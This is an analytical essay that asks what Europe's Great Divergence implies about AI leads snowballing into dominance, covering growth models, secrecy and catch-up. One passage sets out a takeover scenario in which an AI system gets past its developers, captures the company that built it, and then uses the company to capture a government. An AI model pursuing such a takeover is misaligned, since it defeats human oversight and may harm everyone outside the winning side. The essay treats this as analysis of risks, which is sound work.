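# What the Great Divergence can and cannot show about AI snowballing

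## What is being compared, and who makes the comparison?

The Great Divergence is the widening of the gap in wealth and power between Western Europe and the rest of the world. By the end of the nineteenth century, a few European states and the countries their emigrants had founded in North America and Australasia were far richer than everyone else and dominated most of the globe. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz popularized the term with his 2000 book *The Great Divergence*. Some people who think about the future of artificial intelligence see a precedent here, because if one region could turn a modest lead into dominance, perhaps one country, company or AI system could do the same, only faster. Others draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same period.

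### The Great Divergence in outline

In 1500 Western Europe was one of several prosperous regions, and it had not always been prosperous. *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai, 2025) estimates that in the eleventh century Britain's GDP per head (annual output divided by population) was less than half that of Kaifeng Fu, the region around the capital of Song dynasty China. European expansion began with the ocean voyages of the 1490s and the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru in the 1520s and 1530s. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain in about 1760. Over the following century Britain took control of most of India and defeated China in the first Opium War of 1839–42. After 1880 it joined the other European powers in partitioning Africa.

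The income gap looks modest at the start. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2021), in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, put GDP per head in China as a whole in 1700 at 55 percent of that of the European leader, then the Netherlands. That comparison favours Europe because it sets an empire of 138 million people against a country of 1.9 million. China's richest region, probably the Yangzi Delta around modern Shanghai, was still close to the Dutch level. By the 1820s it had dropped to about half. The worldwide gap kept widening for more than a century after that. Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014), in *GDP per capita since 1820*, found that the richest countries were about five times as wealthy as the poorest in 1820 and more than thirty times as wealthy in 1950.

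Historians still disagree about whether the divergence began before or after about 1750. In *Dating the Great Divergence*, Goldstone (2021) finds no sustained strong growth in north-western Europe before then, and perhaps none before 1800. Broadberry replies in *Historical national accounting and dating the Great Divergence* that Britain and Holland had been holding on to their gains since the mid-fourteenth century, which fits a start around 1700.

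Europeans conquered some places before Europe led in income. Spain ruled Mexico and Peru when the Yangzi Delta was still richer per head than Britain. Someone who says that Europe "pulled ahead" may therefore mean either conquest or income, and a forecast about AI that uses the phrase is ambiguous in the same way.

### Snowballing and decisive strategic advantage

Snowballing is a process in which being ahead makes an actor pull further ahead. An AI firm is snowballing if its better models help it build the next ones faster than its competitors can, so that a one-year lead grows to two. A firm that stays one year ahead for a decade is not snowballing, because its lead isn't growing.

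The leader in an AI snowball could overpower everyone else if it gained what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and whatever else counts that is large enough to make its holder able to achieve "complete world domination". The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo points out in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that an actor with this ability might be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try and fail through bad luck.

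No European state clearly reached Bostrom's threshold. Britain acquired the largest empire in history and still had to reckon with France, Russia, Germany and the United States. Europe as a whole can be called a near miss, but only if we treat its states as a single actor, and they spent much of the period at war with one another. A snowball can also stop well short of the threshold. A country might pull steadily ahead in income, and stay ahead for generations, without ever being able to conquer its rivals.

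### How the comparison entered the AI debate

In 2019 Kokotajlo heard Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, say that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". At that pace a century of change would take one to ten years. People used the slogan to argue against the idea of a single winner. Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had popularized a scenario in which one project's AI improves itself in isolation until it can overpower everyone. Those who cited Christiano thought this very unrealistic. They expected continuous growth across many projects. Ideas would spread between the projects through trade and theft, and coalitions would form to balance any front-runner.

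Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted the slogan but drew the other conclusion. (A soft takeoff, or slow takeoff, is a gradual arrival of powerful AI.) He estimated at least a 30 percent chance that a single project or AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage even in the future Christiano describes, though he later withdrew a central step of the argument.

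Both sides were roughly right about the history. The leading industrial powers kept one another in check, but they pulled far ahead of everyone else. Kokotajlo thinks any great power of 1910 could have taken over Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not stood in the way. What this history implies for AI therefore depends a good deal on whether the runners-up will be close rivals, like Germany in 1880, or far behind, like Qing China.

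CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, has since used the slogan in textbook material to explain what a slow takeoff is. Kokotajlo went on to lead the scenario *AI 2027*. According to an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, it opens with the claim that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had.

In January 2026 the US Council of Economic Advisers published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, which asked whether AI will bring a second Great Divergence if it proves as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. The council cites estimates from a 2022 article by Cristian Alonso and colleagues, "Will the AI revolution cause a great divergence?", which had already asked the question. In their analysis, divergence occurs if AI substitutes mainly for unskilled labour, the kind that poor countries have most of. The gap between rich and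 poor countries could therefore widen without any front-runner snowballing.

The council's framing differs from Kokotajlo's in other ways too. It writes about nations and how those that adopt AI benefit. Nextgov, in *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026), described the main purpose of the council's paper as documenting a divide between wealthy countries that can afford to invest in AI and developing countries that may fall behind. Many countries can be on the winning side of such a divide, as they were in the Great Divergence. The council also takes the American side, presenting the administration's policies as the groundwork for American "dominance" in AI and closing with the president's actions to keep the country in front.

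Most importantly, the council generally excludes artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform all the intellectual tasks humans can. The forecasts it collects for more limited AI range from a GDP gain of about 1 percent to one of 45 percent, mostly over ten years. If the highest forecast came true for the United States while another country gained nothing, the ratio between their incomes would widen by a factor of 1.45. Between 1820 and 1950, the ratio between the richest and poorest countries widened about sixfold, or roughly 1.4 percent a year, compared with nearly 4 percent a year in the hypothetical case. Even the top forecast therefore describes a divergence that is faster than the first but much smaller, unless it continued for decades. But for AI that could do all human work, the council cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson of 45 percent growth every year.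 Kokotajlo and Christiano were arguing about a world closer to Hanson's.

### A country, a company or an AI system

The leader can be a country, a company, or an AI system acting against its developers' wishes. European history is relevant to each in a different way.

A country is the closest match to Britain in 1800. It also has territory, taxes and armed forces, and we can measure its lead with the same figures for output and weapons. Christiano agreed, in a remark Kokotajlo quotes in his later review, that a major power might pull ahead of others technologically and eventually win a war with ease, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. But the match is imperfect, because the winner of the Great Divergence was a region full of competing countries. A forecast that the United States or China will outrun everybody needs an example of one country getting far enough ahead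 of even its closest peers to dominate them, and there is no such example between 1500 and 1900.

A company is subject to somebody else's laws. It normally has no army, and its host government can tax it, regulate it or seize it. Christiano's concession about major powers did not extend to companies. Kokotajlo answered that he was imagining a corporation taking over the US government, not going to war with it. The corporation would use lobbying and activism made more effective by technology, and perhaps some skulduggery. National income figures are of little help for that scenario. The better precedents are small organisations that gained control of much larger ones. One from the period is the English East India Company, a trading firm that came to govern much of India, but it had an army, which is one reason to be careful with the parallel.

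An AI system would begin as a company's property, with no territory and no legal income of its own. It would have to get past its developers first, and the lead that matters is its lead over human beings, regardless of how its maker ranks among other makers. Kokotajlo writes that when he pictures a corporation capturing a government, he usually assumes that AIs the corporation built or bought have already captured the corporation. In that sequence, the AI system gains control of the company and then uses it to take control of the country. The obvious European parallel is conquest, in which strangers with unfamiliar abilities and their own aims arrive among people who cannot easily judge what they can do. But the conquerors came from outside with states behind them, whereas an AI system would be working inside the economy that supplies its chips and electricity. The stakes also differ, because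 some human beings share in the victory if a country wins, but they may not if the winner is an AI system with other purposes.

### What an analogy can do

Kokotajlo called his 2019 essay an argument by analogy to historical cases, and at best one argument among many. Such an analogy can serve three purposes, which require very different amounts of evidence.

The least demanding use of a historical case is to show that something is possible, because one genuine example is enough. The rise of Europe refutes the claim that a minority of the world's population could never outgrow and subdue most of the rest. But it is only partly an example of what is under discussion here, because a group of states did it and no single actor ever has.

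An analogy can also suggest a mechanism, but that requires knowing what caused the earlier outcome and finding the same causal links in the new setting. Pomeranz attributed Britain's divergence to coal and colonies. If he was right, a forecaster has to identify what would play the same role for an AI leader, and whether rivals could get it too. If the cause was instead that new techniques made further techniques easier to find, AI research looks like a closer parallel. Whether the Industrial Revolution broke from earlier growth trends is also open to dispute. AI Impacts, in *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020), notes that if industrial growth was a highly improbable break with the past, this would suggest that new technologies can sometimes transform the world economy by themselves. Its own check, which it calls very crude, put the Industrial Revolution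 almost exactly on the earlier trend.

The most ambitious use of the Great Divergence is to estimate a base rate, meaning how often leads of a given size end in dominance. That requires a list of leads chosen without regard to how they turned out, including Song China and the Dutch Republic as well as Britain. One success doesn't give a rate without the total number of leads. Kokotajlo's figure of 30 percent did not come from such a count, and he presented it as a judgment.

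How far the comparison holds depends on four differences between the cases. The first is how quickly rivals copy the leader, since a lead cannot compound if rivals soon erase it. The second is that Europe was made up of many competing states, while a company, or many copies of one AI system, might act as one. The third is that the European process took centuries, and a contest lasting months would give everyone, including the leader, far less opportunity to build, spy, form alliances or change course. The fourth is a selection effect in the evidence, because people study the Great Divergence for having ended in dominance and write less about leads that came to nothing.

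## When does a small lead grow, and when does it shrink?

One country's lead over another grows in percentage terms only if the leader's growth rate is higher than the follower's. If two countries both grow at 2 percent a year and one starts 11 percent richer, then after a century both are about seven times as rich as they were, and the leader is still 11 percent ahead. The follower still needs a little over five years to reach the leader's current level. Economists call growth at a constant percentage rate exponential, and the richest countries have grown roughly this way since the nineteenth century.

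### Growth that speeds up

Tom Davidson describes one way this could happen in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. At present, a country that gets richer does not automatically get more workers. Davidson argues that it would if AI and robots could do all human work, because it could spend its output on building more of them. These would produce more output to spend on building still more, so the growth rate itself would rise, which is called superexponential growth. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

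He illustrates the argument with this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant. In an economy that follows the equation, the growth rate is always k times current output, so it doubles whenever output doubles.

Let k be 0.1, with the leader starting at 1.0 and the follower at 0.9. At first, the leader grows at 10 percent a year and the follower at 9 percent.

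| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Years the follower is behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.64 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| 9 | 10.0 | 4.74 | 2.11 | 1.11 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 8.26 | 12.1 | 1.11 |

An 11 percent advantage becomes a twelvefold one in under ten years, even though the follower reaches each level of output exactly 1.11 years after the leader. The ratio widens because the leader's output grows by a larger factor over each successive 1.11 years.

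A lead also grows whenever a follower gets a boost to growth later than the leader, as Latham-Proença shows in *Catch-up growth after AI* (2026). In the central scenario, AI raises growth by 16 percentage points in the richest economies, and poor countries get the same boost ten years later. The delay eventually leaves poor countries with about a fifth of the income they would have had without it, because e^(0.16 × 10) is 4.95. A companion post, Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), compares this to cyclists who reach a downhill stretch thirty seconds apart and end up farther apart even if they pedal equally hard. Once every country has the full boost, growth is exponential again and the income ratio between rich and poor countries stops growing, but nothing in the model reduces it.

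A large lead therefore requires the acceleration to last. If growth in Davidson's example stopped rising at 20 percent a year, a rate the leader reaches in year 5, the ratio would settle at about 1.25. Growth must have some ceiling, because the equation gives the leader infinite output in year 10. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of world population, and that it became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead been slowing since the 1960s.

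AI research might accelerate before the wider economy does. A standard equation for the growth of a technology, which *The Singularity Has a Distribution* applies to software, is:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. If AI does the research, E grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises over time if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

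A feedback loop can exist without producing an acceleration. Better computer chips have long powered better chip-design tools, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out, and limits on computing power and training data may slow AI research just as other bottlenecks slowed earlier technologies. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found from a rough calculation that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they seemed to be getting stronger.

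### Ideas kept and ideas shared

Davidson's two economies live entirely off their own output. AI developers don't. They read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and build on shared software. Kokotajlo allowed for this in his 2019 essay, in answer to people who told him that no project could overpower the world unless it innovated faster than everyone else combined. His model works like this:

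1. Several projects do research, and each makes discoveries at its own rate.
2. A project that makes a discovery either publishes it or keeps it secret.
3. Every project can use all the published discoveries, plus the ones it has kept.
4. The project with the largest secret hoard can therefore use more discoveries than any other project.
5. The leader adds to its hoard slightly faster than the runner-up does, so the gap between them grows.

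Suppose 1,000 discoveries are public, the leader has kept another 100 secret, and the runner-up has kept another 10 secret. The leader can use 1,100 discoveries and the runner-up 1,010. The rest of the world may be making nearly all the new discoveries, but that doesn't help the runner-up overtake, because the leader can use them too. Kokotajlo added that a project should progress faster the more discoveries it can use, which would widen the gap faster. He pictured the leading companies going quiet and living off investors or governments for five years or so while they accumulated secret discoveries.

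He later found a flaw, which he explains in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had shown that the leader's lead in ideas, meaning the number of useful discoveries it has and its rival lacks, would grow. But his argument about world domination required a lead in time, meaning how long the rival needs to reach the leader's current position.

A lead counted in ideas and a lead counted in years can move in opposite directions. If a rival gains 10 ideas a year, a 30-idea lead puts the leader 3 years ahead. If everybody speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 100 ideas a year, and the same lead shrinks to 0.3 years, or less than four months. The leader hasn't lost any ideas, but it would now need a 300-idea lead to be 3 years ahead.

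How much the lead in time shrinks depends on where the faster progress comes from. If every project keeps all its ideas to itself, Kokotajlo writes, two projects are like identical cars accelerating one after the other up a motorway ramp. The distance between them grows, but a car that was three seconds ahead on the ramp is still three seconds ahead on the motorway. Davidson's follower, always 1.11 years behind, is like the second car.

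Now suppose that 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which Kokotajlo compares to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. Progress speeds up until the leader gains 100 ideas a year, 90 of them public and 10 its own, while the runner-up gains the same 90 and makes 9. After a year, a 30-idea lead has grown to 31. But the runner-up now gains 99 ideas a year, so it can gain 31 in under four months, whereas 30 ideas would have taken it about three years when research ran at a tenth of this pace.

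Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a takeoff of this kind would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. He told a reader that his argument now led to "something close to the opposite conclusion". However, he thought that doing about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research inside one corporation at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. The 30 percent is a guess, but a larger share does help, since a leader that makes more of its own progress shares less of its acceleration with its rivals.

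The lead in ideas may be what matters after all. When another reader asked Kokotajlo about this, he answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". A country with thirty secret weapons has them whether its rival needs three years or three months to copy them. The shorter delay gives the country less time to use them, but it may need less time if everything else has also sped up.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

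The simplest version of Davidson's argument is that whichever country has the largest economy when growth becomes superexponential will outgrow all the others. For that country to produce nearly everything, growth would have to become fast enough to double output every couple of years. Davidson thinks doubling times could plausibly fall to weeks eventually. He looks for economic obstacles, leaving aside the possibility that other countries would go to war to stop the leading country.

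Trade makes it harder for a leader to pull ahead because countries that trade extensively grow as if they were one economy. If the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output, stopped trading with other countries, they could still trade among themselves, and their larger combined economy would outgrow the American one. Davidson infers that a country or trading bloc has to start with more than half of world output to win. It could then outgrow everyone else without trading with them, so it could also keep trading and accept only deals that preserved its advantage.

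He thinks the country that leads in AI could plausibly pass the threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar increase would bring the United States to about 70 percent. Eight times the American share of a quarter would be 200 percent, so the calculation makes sense only if it multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3. Britain is weak evidence for such a jump, because it started from a very small share, which is much easier to multiply, and never came near producing half of the world's output. A bloc is a more realistic candidate, because the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

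The leader would also lose access to whatever it could not make itself. No country can produce advanced computer chips alone, and the United States would have to rediscover everything the Dutch firm ASML knows about the machines that make them. Davidson accepts that a sudden break would damage the economy. But if it cut output to a third everywhere, as he imagines, a country that had more than half of total output would still have more than half. If its economy then doubled every year, or every week, it would soon make up the loss. The country could also decouple gradually, or use the threat of a break to negotiate better terms.

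This reply depends on both sides losing the same share of their output. Suppose the leader starts with 60 percent of world output and keeps a third of its output, while the rest of the world keeps two thirds. The leader would then have 43 percent of world output and would no longer be on course to outgrow the rest of the world. The result therefore depends heavily on which side can more easily replace what the other used to supply.

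A bloc also risks being split by its own members. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the other 25, and people who foresee this may prefer not to form the bloc. Davidson suggests that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together. A single country faces less of this risk because its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away.

The objection he finds most convincing is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. He concludes that the United States or China probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying.

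This would be even harder for a company. In Davidson's scenario, the company first gains a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It then has to build more physical capital than the rest of the world owns (about $400 trillion) before a rival catches up. If it started with $1 trillion of robots and factories and had nine months, its capital would have to double about every month, since $1 trillion × 2⁹ is $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that such capital would take about a year to double just after artificial general intelligence arrives, though he later added that faster doubling is more plausible if a burst of software progress comes first. The company would also have to keep its government from intervening during all of this.

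Even a country that outgrew all the others might not stay ahead, because it would stop growing once it had discovered everything there was to discover, and the others could then catch up. Davidson thinks it could make its lead permanent by using it to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would hold nearly all the available energy. A country with 90 percent of world output might not need any special advantage in claiming these resources, since a proportional share would be enough to make its 90 percent share last.

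### How followers catch up

Followers can adopt what others have already discovered, which gives them a large advantage. The economist Robert Lucas built a model of the world economy around this in *Some Macroeconomics for the 21st Century* (2000), simulating countries that begin to industrialize at different dates. In the model, the later a country starts, the further behind it is, and the faster it grows at first.

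Lucas (2007), in *Trade and the Diffusion of the Industrial Revolution*, gives a formula for this:

follower's growth rate = μ × (H/h)^θ

The leader grows at the rate μ, H/h is the leader's income per head divided by the follower's, and θ measures how strongly knowledge spills over from the leader to the follower. Lucas set μ at 2 percent a year and found that a θ of about two thirds fitted most of the economies open to trade between 1960 and 2000. With these values, a country with 30 percent of American income per head would grow at about 4.5 percent a year.

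The follower's extra growth shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower approaches the leader without overtaking it. Under the formula, a country that starts at 30 percent of the leader's income reaches about 62 percent after 52 years. With catch-up growth, it reaches the leader's starting income in 33 years, compared with 60 if both countries grew at 2 percent.

Older records fit the same pattern. Income per head took more than fifty years to rise from $2,000 to $4,000 in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, but generally only ten to twenty years in countries that reached $2,000 after 1950. However, Lucas estimated the formula using only open economies, because he wanted to describe what a country could achieve if bad policies and wars did not get in the way. Economists also disagree about whether openness to trade made those countries grow.

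The formula fails for the very poorest countries, even open ones. It implies that they should grow fastest, with no upper limit on the rate, but Indonesia and Sri Lanka grew far more slowly than it predicts. Lucas's explanation is that a largely illiterate farming society has few people who can absorb the new technology. In a related model by the economist Nancy Stokey, an economy that takes in too little technology stagnates at a minimal level that no longer depends on what the leaders discover.

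The knowledge a follower needs to start with also varies by industry. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Stojkoski, 2025) presents a model in which simple industries grow fastest in the least capable economies, while demanding industries grow fastest where some of the necessary skills already exist. Trade figures and local data from the United States and Brazil broadly matched the model. A leader in a difficult technology may therefore pull away from countries that lack the basics while its closest rivals catch up. For an AI leader, the important rivals are the ones with trained researchers and many chips.

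### Private feedback against diffusion

Lucas's leader grows at a steady 2 percent, while Davidson's grows faster and faster. We can add a catch-up bonus to Davidson's example to see what happens when a follower can copy an accelerating leader. Suppose the follower gains an extra 20 percentage points of growth a year when the leader is twice its size, and proportionally less when the gap is smaller.

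At the start the leader is 11 percent ahead, so the bonus is 2.2 points, which more than offsets the leader's one-point advantage in growth. The ratio falls from 1.11 to about 1.07 by year 5. By then the leader is growing much faster, but copying is no faster than before, so the ratio starts to rise, reaching 1.16 in year 9 and 2.2 in year 9.9. Copying has kept the lead well below the twelvefold advantage the leader would otherwise have had, but it hasn't stopped the snowballing. If copying sped up in proportion to the leader's growth, the gap would keep shrinking.

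Whether copying speeds up when the leader grows faster matters more than most of the other details. In Lucas's formula it does, because the follower's growth is a multiple of the leader's. If the leader grew at 20 percent a year instead of 2 percent, the follower would close the gap ten times as quickly. Latham-Proença fixes the delay at ten years, however fast the leader grows. Kokotajlo, commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, expects leaks and spying to continue at an ordinary human pace while research speeds up. Davidson expects a lot of copying unless governments work hard to prevent it.

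An industry can also accelerate without any one member pulling ahead. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, simulated three AI labs that were each too weak to sustain an acceleration alone. Because they shared improvements freely, they accelerated together, and the first lab to reach superintelligence got there 2.8 years after human-level AI. In another version, the labs were more secretive and the strongest one got more powerful feedback from its own improvements. The gaps between them gradually widened, and the leader took 6.1 years to go from human-level AI to superintelligence. Burtsev chose the numbers to show how the mechanisms differ, so the durations are not forecasts.

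The model depends on a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It measures how much further improvement each improvement produces, relative to how quickly research is getting harder. Gains build on themselves if the number is above one and fade if it is below one.

Suppose two labs are identical except that one is slightly ahead. Each has a reproduction number of 1.3 for its own feedback and 0.6 for the feedback it receives from the other. Ignoring delays, Burtsev's equations imply that both labs accelerate if the sum of these numbers is above one, and that the lead grows if their difference is above one. Here the sum is 1.9 and the difference is 0.7, so both labs accelerate while the gap between them closes.

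If the labs became more secretive and the number for sharing fell to 0.1, the difference would be 1.2 and the lead would grow. The leader therefore snowballs only if its private feedback exceeds what diffuses to the rival by enough to overcome the rising difficulty of research.

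## Did Europe's dominance grow out of a small early lead?

People who cite Europe as a case of snowballing assume that its early lead was small and that the lead grew because Europe was ahead. A lead can also grow because of a lasting advantage. A country with good harbours, for example, may pull away from a landlocked neighbour for centuries, even if it started out poorer. Which description fits Europe depends on what drove its rise. Economists have traced that rise to constant war, to Atlantic trade, and to high wages combined with cheap coal, and each explanation contains some kind of feedback loop.

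### War and gunpowder

Europe has about 8 percent of the world's land, but Europeans conquered or colonised more than 80 percent of the world between 1492 and 1914, according to Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?* They relied heavily on gunpowder weapons, although the Chinese had invented these and armies in Asia and the Middle East used them expertly. The economic historian Philip Hoffman argues in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* that Europeans developed the technology further because their rulers were competing in a winner-take-all tournament.

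In a simple version of such a tournament, two rulers fight over a prize worth 100, and each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of their combined military effort. If a unit of effort costs each of them 1, each does best to buy 25 units. Each then has an even chance of winning and expects to gain 25, minus the fixed cost of keeping an army and navy. If the fixed cost is 10, both will fight. Suppose instead that one ruler is bad at collecting taxes, so a unit costs him 3. His expected gain before the fixed cost falls to about 6, so he stays at home. Heavy military spending therefore requires a valuable prize, cheap taxation and opponents of similar strength.

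The feedback comes from learning by doing. Armies that constantly use guns learn how to improve them, enemies copy whatever worked, and both sides start the next war with better guns. *Review of Hoffman, Why did Europe Conquer the World?* (Daudin 2016) lists four conditions for fast learning: frequent wars, high military spending, the use of gunpowder, and few obstacles to the spread of military innovations. In Hoffman's account, only Europe met all four continuously. China, Russia and the Ottoman Empire had to deal with nomads, against whom guns were less useful. Japan was at peace under the Tokugawa shoguns, and India's warring leaders struggled to raise money.

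China's record supports the idea that progress depended on war. Peter Turchin, in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, notes that Chinese gun-making advanced quickly during the wars that brought the Ming and Qing dynasties to power, and stagnated once a dynasty had unified the country. He doubts Hoffman's claim that European rulers were unusually fond of glory, but he thinks the theory works without it, because intense war eliminates states that are bad at fighting. The number of independent European states fell from more than 500 to about 30 between 1450 and 1914.

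This loop is not quite a snowball, because it did not depend on an early lead. European rulers kept fighting one another, which improved their weapons, and those weapons would have improved just as fast if Europe had started behind China. The loop also doesn't give any state a runaway lead, because a state far ahead of its rivals would have ended the wars that produced the learning.

The main objection is that better weapons do not explain Europe's conquests. J. C. Sharman, a scholar of international relations, argues in *Myths of military revolution* that the innovations that transformed war inside Europe were absent from European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas. He thinks Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution by finding local allies, and especially by deferring to powerful non-Western rulers. Turchin's dating fits this account better than it fits an early military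 lead, since he thinks Europe pulled ahead of China in weaponry only by 1700 or perhaps 1800. The objection is weaker for the nineteenth century, when Europeans fought with industrial weapons.

### Conquest and income

In Hoffman's account, as Daudin describes it, the same institutions made both conquest and modern economic growth possible. Hoffman does not argue that conquest made Europe rich, and Daudin calls it the "sibling rather than the mother" of that growth. Daudin adds that most of the conquest happened before the Industrial Revolution.

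Europe's dominance grew out of a small early lead in the Americas, but less so elsewhere. Outside the Americas, Europeans held at most some coastal ports until well into the eighteenth century, according to the Asian Review of Books' review of Sharman's *Empires of the Weak*. By a count that the historian Daniel Headrick popularised, Europeans controlled about 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 percent in 1914. More than half of the expansion therefore came after British industrialisation had begun.

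In the sixteenth century, Spain took an enormous territory without a large lead in income, helped by diseases that killed much of the local population. After about 1750, Europeans took most of Asia and Africa while their lead in income and weapons was growing. Only the later episode resembles the forecast that an economic lead will turn into dominance. The earlier one is more worrying in one respect, because it implies that an actor need not be richer than its victims to overpower them.

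### Atlantic trade

*The Rise of Europe* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005) begins with the observation that growth in Western Europe after 1500 was concentrated in the countries that traded across the Atlantic: Britain, France, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain. This table compares their income per head with that of other regions, in dollars of constant purchasing power, using figures from the economic historian Angus Maddison.

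| Year | Atlantic traders | Rest of Western Europe | China and India |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 721 | 851 | 575 |
| 1600 | 916 | 908 | 577 |
| 1700 | 1,079 | 981 | 574 |
| 1820 | 1,322 | 1,095 | 576 |

Trade profits were too small to explain Europe's dominance directly. Trade in goods with the rest of the world came to less than 4 percent of Western Europe's output before 1800. Even on a generous estimate, profits from trade with poorer regions paid for less than 15 percent of British investment in the late eighteenth century.

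Acemoglu and his co-authors therefore propose an indirect route:

1. Atlantic trade enriches merchants outside the royal court.
2. The merchants use their wealth to demand limits on the power of the crown.
3. These limits make property safer and let more people enter profitable businesses.
4. Investment and trade grow, which makes the merchants stronger still.

The process could start only where the crown was already too weak to keep the trade for itself. In Spain and Portugal, and to a large extent in France, the monarchy and its allies took most of the early profits, and merchants never became strong enough to force a change.

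Several pieces of evidence support this. Institutional constraints on rulers, scored from 1 to 7, rose from an average of 1.75 in 1500 to 4 in 1800 among the Atlantic trading countries, while the rest of Western Europe scored just below 2 in both years. Atlantic ports grew about 120 percent more than other cities between the fourteenth century and 1800, but Mediterranean ports grew no faster than inland cities. In Spain and Portugal nearly all the extra growth stayed in the Atlantic ports, whereas British cities away from the Atlantic also grew steadily. There was no sign that fighting more wars made countries more urban, which fits Hoffman's view that war made Europe better at conquest without making it richer.

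Koch, Stojkoski and Hidalgo reached a similar result by another method in *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* (2025). They trained a model to estimate regional incomes from the birthplaces, deathplaces and occupations of more than 560,000 historical figures. Income per head in British and Dutch regions with Atlantic ports rose fivefold between 1300 and 1850, while such regions in France, Spain and Portugal had no sustained growth. The test is not fully independent, because they trained the model on later versions of Maddison's figures.

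The theory's weak point is that it rests largely on two successes, Britain and the Netherlands. The two countries had much in common besides merchants and weak kings, and with so few cases it is hard to say which shared feature mattered. The Dutch also stopped pulling ahead in the eighteenth century, although their merchants had as much political power as any in Europe.

Of the explanations considered here, this one comes closest to a snowball, because in it wealth from trade produces institutions that produce more wealth. But the Atlantic traders did not start with a lead, as they were about 15 percent poorer than the rest of Western Europe in 1500. Their growth did not speed up either. Maddison's figures imply that their income per head grew by about 0.24 percent a year in the sixteenth century, 0.16 percent in the seventeenth and 0.17 percent from 1700 to 1820. The gap with China and India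 widened because incomes there did not grow. Acemoglu and his co-authors call the early figures "no more than educated guesses", so small differences between centuries mean little, but the figures show no sign of an accelerating lead before industrialisation.

### High wages and cheap coal

The economic historian Robert Allen explains the Industrial Revolution by prices. He argues that labour was expensive and coal was cheap in eighteenth-century Britain, so a machine that burned coal to save labour could pay for itself there but would have lost money elsewhere.

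Suppose a machine costs 50 a year and does the work of two people. If each earns 30 a year, the machine saves 60 in wages and is worth buying. If each earns 20, it saves only 40, so hiring people is cheaper. Wages also affect inventors, who have little reason to spend years developing a machine that nobody will buy.

*Industrial Revolution*, a wiki page that summarises the argument, describes a feedback loop in which machines made workers more productive, which raised their wages and so created demand for more machines. If wages in the example rose to 40, a machine costing 75 a year would become worth buying as well. Britain also gained expertise in building machines, which made later ones easier to design.

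Part of Allen's evidence is that the spinning jenny, an early machine for spinning cotton, would have paid its owner well in Britain, barely in France and not at all in India. Early steam engines burned so much coal that they were useful mainly at coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing, and Britain had far more of these mines than any other country.

Critics dispute that the first machines replaced expensive workers. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (2019), collected records of the earnings of hand spinners, most of whom were women and children. They found that wages were low and did not rise much before the spinning machines arrived. Also, if British workers earned more because they produced more, their labour was not really expensive, because an employer cares about the cost of a yard of cloth rather than the daily wage.

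The loop was weak at first. Allen found in separate work that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12 percent, so rising wages can't have been pushing employers very hard to buy machines. The process also eventually helped Britain's rivals, because as engineers reduced the coal an engine needed, engines became worth buying in countries where coal was expensive and labour cheap.

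### Windfalls

In *The Great Divergence*, Kenneth Pomeranz doubts that Britain had any general advantage over the Yangzi Delta before about 1800. He argues that both regions were running short of land, which had to supply food, fuel, timber and fibre for clothing. Britain escaped this shortage because it had coal close to its industrial centres and could import the products of land in the Americas (historians call such land "ghost acres"). He calculates that replacing the cotton Britain imported in 1830 with home-grown wool would have taken about 23 million acres of pasture, more than all the farmland in the country.

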